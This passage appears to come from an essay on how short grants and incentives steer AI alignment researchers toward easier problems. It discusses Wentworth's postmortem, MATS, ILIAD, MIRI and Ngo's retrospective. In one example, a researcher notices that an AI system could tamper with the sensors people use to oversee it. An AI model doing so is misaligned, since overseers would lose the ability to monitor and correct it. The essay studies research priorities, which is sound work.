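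Wentworth's argument rests on few assumptions. Some problems produce visible results sooner than others, and researchers and funders use visible results to decide whether to continue. Nobody can easily measure how much a project improves humanity's chances, so a project's importance does little to make up for slow results. Over time, a growing share of the field works on easier problems. Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problems might also be the right ones, since this selection would favor them either way.

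The effect could be very large. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone working on a hard problem has a 30% chance of a visible result in any six months, and someone working on an easy problem has an 80% chance. Each needs a new result to get the next six-month grant. The chances of winning three renewals in a row are

0.3³ ≈ 2.7% and 0.8³ ≈ 51%.

If equal numbers of people start on each problem, those on the easy one will outnumber the others by about 19 to 1 after three renewals. Now suppose that everyone gets a single 18-month grant and needs only one result by the end. The chances become

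1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% and 1 − 0.2³ ≈ 99%,

a ratio of only 1.5 to 1. The funder's taste in research is the same in both cases, but the longer grant removes most of the selection.

Some researchers say they have felt this pressure. One said in the discussion that junior researchers have an incentive to grind out papers for too long. The same researcher said they would have stopped sooner if short grants had not required visible progress. A commenter speaking from MATS's perspective regretted that scholars had to write competitive grant applications so early in their careers, and wanted some of them to have a year or two without six-month deadlines. At Dovetail, Altair had also noticed that experiments led to papers more easily than attempts to prove theorems did.

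Wentworth thinks people also turn away from hard problems before any funder gets involved. His third character, Carol, is studying the same problem as Alice when she realises that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how to manage without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to start and goes back to something easier. Later she finds a reason why the easier work is useful. If this usually happens, longer grants would not help researchers like Carol much.

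AI companies also have an incentive to favor safety views that are compatible with building powerful AI quickly. Wentworth describes a chief executive who consults two safety experts and adopts the views of the one whose arguments are easier to reconcile with that goal.

### Were the newcomers the problem?

Wentworth mostly blamed recruitment. He wrote that student clubs associated with effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) had been the main way into alignment work. They attracted fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, who in his view lacked the knowledge to make a start on the hardest problems. He wanted people with roughly the technical ability of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, though he has no graduate degree himself. He had tried training people without this background and concluded that nothing could replace years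 of technical study.

The commenter from MATS replied that this description was quite wrong for the programme. Only about 20% of scholars in roughly the last four rounds had been undergraduates, and around half of those accepted were working professionals. In the latest round, student safety groups came sixth among the main sources of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, an online course, LessWrong and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. These figures show that Wentworth's picture of the typical scholar was wrong, but they don't rule out an indirect influence from student groups, since some applicants may have joined one years before someone recommended MATS to them.

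Fellowships may still steer capable people towards easy problems after they arrive. A doctoral student in physics, the sort of person Wentworth wanted, wrote in the comments that MATS was the only opening they knew of, but that it seemed likely to lead them into working on easy problems. One commenter told them to go anyway, because even a useless project would give them a chance to argue about priorities with other researchers. Another thought it would use up the motivation they needed for original work and surround them with people who expected more conventional research. Neither had evidence about what happens to physicists who attend.

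### Easy problems may be the right ones

The main objection to the postmortem was that choosing problems you can make progress on is often good judgement. A reviewer who disliked the post thought much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was correct prioritisation. Another commenter disputed his central example, arguing that no theorem shows that debate is useless or that Alice was right to give up on her problem, and that practical methods sometimes work despite serious theoretical objections.

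Theorists also disagree about which problems are the hard ones. Paul Christiano, who has worked on both theory and trained models, once listed 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky. One commenter argued that theorists' persistence has little value if most of them have chosen the wrong hard problem. The commenter guessed that clinging to a doomed approach had historically done as much damage as streetlighting, which means choosing problems because they are easy to work on. If so, theorists would benefit from funders who insist on some results.

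Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, compared the situation with the early history of language models. Many academics thought these models only appeared to understand, and some dismissed simply making them bigger as unoriginal, but that work turned out to matter a great deal. Gao suggested that interpretability might be in a similar position.

Wentworth agreed about interpretability. He thought 90% of it was poor, but that the research that got attention was reasonably well chosen. He thought the field might plausibly solve the core problems if it had about ten times as long as he expected. If Wentworth thinks the most popular subject at MATS has fairly healthy incentives, his complaint can't apply to short fellowships in general and must be mainly about other subjects, such as training models on human feedback.

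Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel objected from within the theory community. He thought mathematical research on alignment was neglected and possibly crucial, but found the blanket dismissal of all other alignment work silly and uninformed. He wrote that research on debate was vital and that alarming demonstrations of AI behaviour probably influenced policy more than long conceptual essays. He also worried that insulting other researchers would make it harder to win support for theory. In a second, more sarcastic reply, he described a physicist called John who writes about other people's work without following it closely.

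A commenter replied that ordinary alignment research could be valuable even if theory needed another researcher more. Wentworth's post might be unfair to many people but still correct about where the next few grants should go. Most objections were to his description of the field, and few people denied that short grants put some pressure on researchers.

### Why abstraction survived

Wentworth appears to be an exception to the idea that short grants drive people away from hard problems. He began on small grants, had to reapply several times and saw two attempts at practical tools fail, yet he kept working on abstraction and funders continued to support him.

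Part of the explanation is Hubinger's wish to give proven researchers a sort of tenure, which makes a manager less likely to react to one bad year. Chance could also have played a part. With the figures above, about 1 in 37 people working on hard problems would still win three renewals in a row, so one survivor is compatible with strong selection. Any theorists who gave up after their first grant would be much harder to find.

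Another, less flattering explanation is that abstraction may be a hard problem that yields frequent intermediate results, and short grants may have favoured it over problems that are just as important but harder to divide up. Wentworth could post a theorem about messages in a chain, then a better definition, then a proof about two observers, while the question of whether AI systems share human concepts stayed open. Alice had no comparable results to show, but Wentworth's research had something in common with Bob's in this respect.

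Little new research on selection theorems followed Wentworth's invitation to work on them, despite some grants. Wentworth himself had left that work to researchers in singular learning theory. Grant deadlines may have contributed to the decline, but nobody can establish that without knowing why other people stopped.

### ILIAD as another way in

Wentworth's favourite exception was ILIAD, the alignment theory conference that Gietelink Oldenziel helped organise. Wentworth thought that most people there could see ways to attack the hard problems and that many were making progress. In the comments he said that physicists know a lot of applied mathematics, so they are more likely to notice when an alignment problem resembles a problem they already know how to solve. He wanted such people to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, with more meetings of their own.

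Conferences select people differently from fellowships. Someone with a university job can attend a conference for a few days and find a collaborator without having to produce anything by the end of a grant. Wentworth and Lorell also published their first write-up of natural latents in conference proceedings.

Ngo has helped pay for this route. He writes in *ricraz's Shortform* that he gave grants to Gietelink Oldenziel and to Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. He has since become more sceptical of conferences in general because he suspects that people may go to them mainly to feel important, though he is less worried about this at agent foundations conferences.

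The ILIAD conference cannot explain how abstraction became central, because Wentworth had already been working on it for about five years when he praised the conference. ILIAD could still affect later research. Gietelink Oldenziel was uncomfortable with Wentworth using it to criticize the rest of the field. He quoted Adam Shai's warning that people who disagree with the mainstream can become permanent outsiders who discuss interesting ideas but never make real progress. A separate community would protect theorists from unsuitable incentives, but they would also miss some useful criticism.

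### MIRI's researchers reached the same subject

Some researchers on MIRI's payroll also studied abstraction. Eisenstat developed "condensation", a theory of concepts. Garrabrant, Eisenstat and four co-authors developed factored space models, which describe how causes at one level of abstraction relate to causes at another. Sabien thinks the agent foundations team produced a great deal of good research, though this is the opinion of a colleague at MIRI. Ngo also credits the team's former members with a lot of great thinking, although much of the field is strongly sceptical of agent foundations.

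These results make it less likely that abstraction needed small grants to become a research topic. Theorists who study an agent inside the world soon have to ask what its model can leave out. Soares reached a similar idea at MIRI before he reviewed Wentworth's, without the pressure of a grant deadline. The problem itself therefore seems to have influenced the choice of subject more than the source of the money did.

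The two groups were not completely independent, though. Wentworth had been publishing for years before some of this work appeared, and MIRI's researchers read him. Garrabrant's co-authors also included Matthias Georg Mayer, who had received a stipend from the Long-Term Future Fund, and Leon Lang, who had attended MATS. Without these grants and training, MIRI might still have reached the same question, but with fewer people to work on it.

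MIRI may also have helped keep the subject small. Kosoy wrote that when the institute essentially declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. Its leaders' pessimism also discouraged people, since anyone who believed them had little reason to start. Researchers could have lost interest for these reasons even if grants had been plentiful.

### Deep learning changed what people could study

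Agent foundations may also be small because neural networks became good enough to experiment on. One critic of the postmortem called agent foundations a castle in the clouds. Early theorists had sometimes imagined agents with unlimited computing power, or with a clear boundary between their thoughts and the outside world. These assumptions did not fit real networks, and on this view the field's biggest mistake was waiting too long to study them.

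A defender of theory replied that scientists in every technical subject use infinite limits to simplify problems. Machine learning researchers also routinely assume a boundary between a system and its environment, which theorists of embedded agency were trying to do without. This is a fair defence of the method, but a newcomer could now run an experiment on a real system in an afternoon, and that would have drawn people away from theory under almost any funding rules.

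Deep learning may have helped research on abstraction more than research on other foundational subjects. Researchers can test whether two networks represent images in similar ways, but many questions in decision theory have no equally obvious experiment. One commenter who was usually critical of agent foundations wanted Wentworth's work funded because experiments on current AI systems seemed to support the natural abstraction hypothesis. Another replied that the mathematics might be correct but of little use. Wentworth's plan requires advanced AI systems to use natural abstractions widely enough for people to find and redirect the systems' goals, and this commenter thought that extremely unlikely.

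### Ngo's retrospective and the replies

The rise of deep learning also brought large salaries. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), Ngo argues that researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic used concern about alignment to justify work that made AI more powerful. He thinks money, prestige and closeness to power made weak arguments seem convincing. He says prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

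One of Ngo's examples begins around 2018. Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike had each proposed a way for people to supervise AI systems on tasks too difficult for people to judge alone. In practice, all three worked on training models with human feedback, which soon produced better language models and helped lead to ChatGPT. They had justified this work as a step towards more principled supervision, but Ngo thinks the next step more or less never came. Their careers resemble Bob's on a much larger scale, but six-month grants were not the cause.

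Ngo's evidence about motives is weaker than his evidence about what people built. He was there for part of this history, but he admits it is hard to know why a particular person accepted an argument. A commenter on the first post in his series offered a simpler explanation, that making AI more capable was easier than making it safe. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, another response to the post, argues that new concepts rarely replace old ones until an experiment forces people to choose. In alignment the theories came first, and much of the striking evidence of AI systems misbehaving came only after 2024. Researchers who preferred familiar methods before then may simply have thought the theories were unproven.

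Jan Kulveit replied to Ngo with an example of how good behaviour can put a research group at a disadvantage. At a retreat in early 2023, his group in Prague discussed several ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them space to write down their reasoning. The members kept these ideas to themselves because they might speed up AI development, and went on studying agents composed of other agents. Kulveit thinks the group would have become richer and better known if it had pursued the language model ideas. Instead it had trouble keeping people and raising money until 2026, when its funding increased.

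Wentworth answered that he could probably earn ten times as much by helping to make AI more capable, but would rather not die. Kulveit thought most people could not keep turning down better pay. In his experience, their beliefs gradually change until the better-paid work seems harmless or even helpful, so they don't knowingly trade safety for money, and clever people find more sophisticated ways to justify the change. Ngo accepted that his standards would exclude many people, and was willing to let the community stay smaller. He also acknowledged that he was recommending sacrifices after gaining money and prestige from OpenAI.

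Ngo has since found that salaried theory work also comes with conditions. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he reports that Resolution offered him a job in agent foundations and then withdrew it because his public political opinions, not his research topic, might make it harder to hire other people.

If Kulveit is right, most researchers who stay in agent foundations care unusually little about what other people reward. A funder would have trouble persuading them to work on a different question, but it can still decide how many of them can afford to continue with their own.
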